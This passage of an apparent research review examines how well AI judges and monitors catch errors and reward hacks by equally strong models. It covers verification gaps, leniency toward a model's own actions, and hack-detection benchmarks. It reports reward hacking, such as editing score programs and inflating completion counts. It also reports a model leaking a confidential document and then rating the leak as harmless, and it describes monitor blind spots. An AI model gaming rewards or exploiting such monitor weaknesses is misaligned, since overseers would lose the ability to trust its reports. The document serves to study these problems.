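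### Errors made by strong models

Even without such selection, some errors are much harder to catch than others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge their own and one another's answers to about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

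The share of errors a judge caught depended heavily on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap wasn't simply due to the strong model failing on harder problems. In the examples they examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

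A judge that catches only 17% of wrong answers is nearly useless as a filter. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, compared with about 92% if the judge catches 68% of wrong answers.

Hard problems led judges to make a different mistake, rejecting correct answers. The judges often seemed to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer was more likely to be wrong when the problem was hard. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. An overseer with this weakness would penalize an agent for good work on the tasks where help is most valuable.

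Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges too. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability. On hard mathematical problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o also made little difference when the generator was strong.

Song and colleagues found that a stronger judge widens the gap and a stronger generator narrows it. In copy-assisted oversight, the generator and the judge improve together, so these effects work against each other. When one model played both roles on mathematics problems, models trained with more computing power removed a larger share of their own errors, at least with some methods of judging. This mildly supports the symmetry argument, since it suggests that a copy can keep up with the agent on ordinary mistakes.

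Zhou and colleagues tested only models from 2024 to mid-2025, most of which answered without the long reasoning that is now common. Two Qwen3 reasoning models were also worse at catching errors by stronger generators, so the general pattern may persist. However, 17% is not an estimate of what a leading model would catch in 2026.

### Tasks where self-checking adds nothing

*Mind the Gap* tested even older models, and its measurements are now mostly of historical interest. But it identified tasks on which models gained little or nothing by checking their own answers. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers improved this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that it learns nothing more by looking at its own answer.

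Song and colleagues also tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen2 model solved only 9% of them, but 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct. The version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing from filtering its solutions this way. A quick check only helps a model that can do it reliably, and Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of marked mathematics in training but very little Sudoku checking.

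When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models still made mistakes, but their judgments no longer separated good answers from bad ones. They also produced a narrower range of answers, possibly because they failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

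Newer evidence qualifies the result about trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could supply the fact themselves. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither supply obscure facts nor judge statements of them, could only judge statements of better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known.

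These models judged answers that the researchers supplied, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own guesses, which may be harder for them to reject. The two results are therefore compatible, and the older result more closely resembles the case of an overseer whose agent makes an honest mistake.

Davidson and colleagues also found that models' judgments can lag behind their answers. After training on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still judged the old one correct, along with the new one. An overseer built from copies of such a model would approve an outdated claim that the agent would no longer make if asked directly.

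### Training a judge to stay ahead

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which can't be graded by checking a final number. Their starting model often declared flawed proofs valid, so its ratings of its own work weren't useful.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. A second model, the verifier, learned to list the issues in a proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its prediction and s is the mathematicians' score.

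Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed errors are real and whether they justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The same check would help with critics that invent flaws to win a debate.

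The verifier's scores then became the reward for a proof generator, which also had to assess its own proof. If the output is in the right format, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The formula measures the accuracy of the self-assessment against the verifier's score, which has an awkward consequence. The table assumes that the self-assessment would otherwise get full marks for quality:

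| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier sees it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the verifier sees it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The generator is rewarded for reporting a flaw only if the verifier also detects it, and it loses 0.24 in reward for reporting a flaw the verifier missed. The reward therefore encourages the generator to predict the verifier's judgment, which matches honest reporting only when the verifier is right.

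Shao and colleagues dealt with this by improving the verifier further. As the generator got better, its mistakes became harder to spot in a single reading. For each new proof, they ran the verifier many times and used the meta-verifier to check every problem it reported. If enough of the reported problems were confirmed, the proof received the lowest score that a confirmed report supported. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They then used the resulting labels to train a better verifier, and started the next generator from that verifier's weights.

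In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human scoring, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. It works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so many unreliable readings can be combined into a good label. The verifier then learns to predict that label in a single reading.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the proofs. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and where the model failed, it could usually identify what was wrong.

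This is strong evidence that near-copies can oversee one another's work on competition mathematics. The task suits them, though, because they can check a complete proof without facts known only to its writer. The labelling procedure can also pass on a shared blind spot. If every run misses a flaw, the procedure labels the proof correct, and training then teaches the next verifier to accept similar proofs. The mathematicians' marks suggest that this rarely mattered for the competition problems, but nobody would notice it in a field without reliable outside marking.

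### Leniency toward one's own turn

Shao and colleagues noticed that when the untrained generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this kind of leniency in 10 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They had the models rate the same action under three conditions. In one, a user presented the action for review in a fresh context. In the other two, the action appeared as the model's own work, either in an earlier turn or in the same response as the rating.

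In one test, Khullar and colleagues had a model rate software patches, which they checked by running the project's tests. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches.

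The effect could be much larger in individual cases. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security hole that someone had tricked them into writing. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Letting models reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

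Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a fresh context, its average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the conversation made the action look like something the model had just done, but it was much weaker for another model's work. When the researchers inserted another model's patches into the conversation as if the judge had written them, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a monitor with another model's patches would therefore miss the bias.

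A copy of the agent that reviews each action in a fresh context therefore largely avoids the bias. The repairs for private facts require developers to share the agent's history with a copy, which they can do by giving it a transcript to examine. Asking the agent at the end of its own run whether it did anything wrong is likely to produce a more lenient answer. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and didn't study long runs with many turns. The patches were ordinary attempts to fix bugs, so 0.99 doesn't show that a fresh copy would catch a patch that training had selected to get past it.

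### Catching reward hacking by equally strong models

Tests of reward hacking address that question more directly, and some use recent models both to write the hacks and to judge them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote simulated programming sessions, about half of which contained a hack. Software engineers checked all 517 sessions in the final set. Leading models from the same period, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, judged the sessions.

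The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score, F1, penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Models had particular trouble with hacks recognizable only by understanding what the code was for, but people did well on these too. *RH-Detect* (2026) likewise reports that changing what the judge sees affects detection about as much as changing the judge. Showing a judge the agent's reasoning does not guarantee that it will catch hacks, since *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors of models trained on flawed rewards failed mainly by missing hacks.

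*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, the most recent large test. It consists of 169 long runs in which GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 did machine-learning research. Every run contained at least one hack, such as training on the test data or editing the program that computes the score. The typical run had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. Judges had to name the exact commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 65 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 also judged the runs, and both scored lower.

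Naming the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so an overseer that only has to lower a rating might do better. But the hacks it uses may make the test too easy. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so Li, Jin and colleagues had GLM-5.2 insert artificial hacks into 128 of the runs. They found the other 41 by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen real runs and then checking the results by hand, which leaves out any hack that the screening missed. Monitors trained on hacks that researchers asked for often fail on hacks that arise in training, according to work cited in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026).

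Kezendirane's own study is small but pairs a model with its own runs. Llama 3.1 8B had to match orders with delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. It tried to cheat in 14 of 60 runs and failed without trying to cheat in 35.

With one set of instructions, a copy of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 cheats and flagged none of the honest failures. With another, it caught 13 but flagged 20 of the honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task, caught 9 with one false positive. A program that applied two simple rules caught all 14, also with one false positive. Llama 3.1 8B is weak and old by 2026 standards, and 14 cheats are too few for precise estimates, so the copy's failure is limited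 evidence about stronger models.

Gemini's response to an unfamiliar exploit is more troubling. In some scripted runs, the agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding and completing orders that nobody had asked for. Neither the instructions nor the two rules mentioned this. Gemini described the extra work accurately in 16 of 20 judgments but never called it manipulation. It did no better when the instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without matching progress, and it also flagged none of 25 new examples. The Llama judge flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that hadn't happened, so an overseer that checked them would have had to dismiss the flags.

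Gemini had the full record of each run and reported the relevant fact, but it didn't connect the extra orders with the higher score. Neither missing information nor unwillingness to report it explains that failure. Kezendirane established the connection by replaying each run, undoing the suspicious steps and recomputing the score. An overseer with a complete record could do the same, but for a new exploit it would first have to work out which steps to undo.
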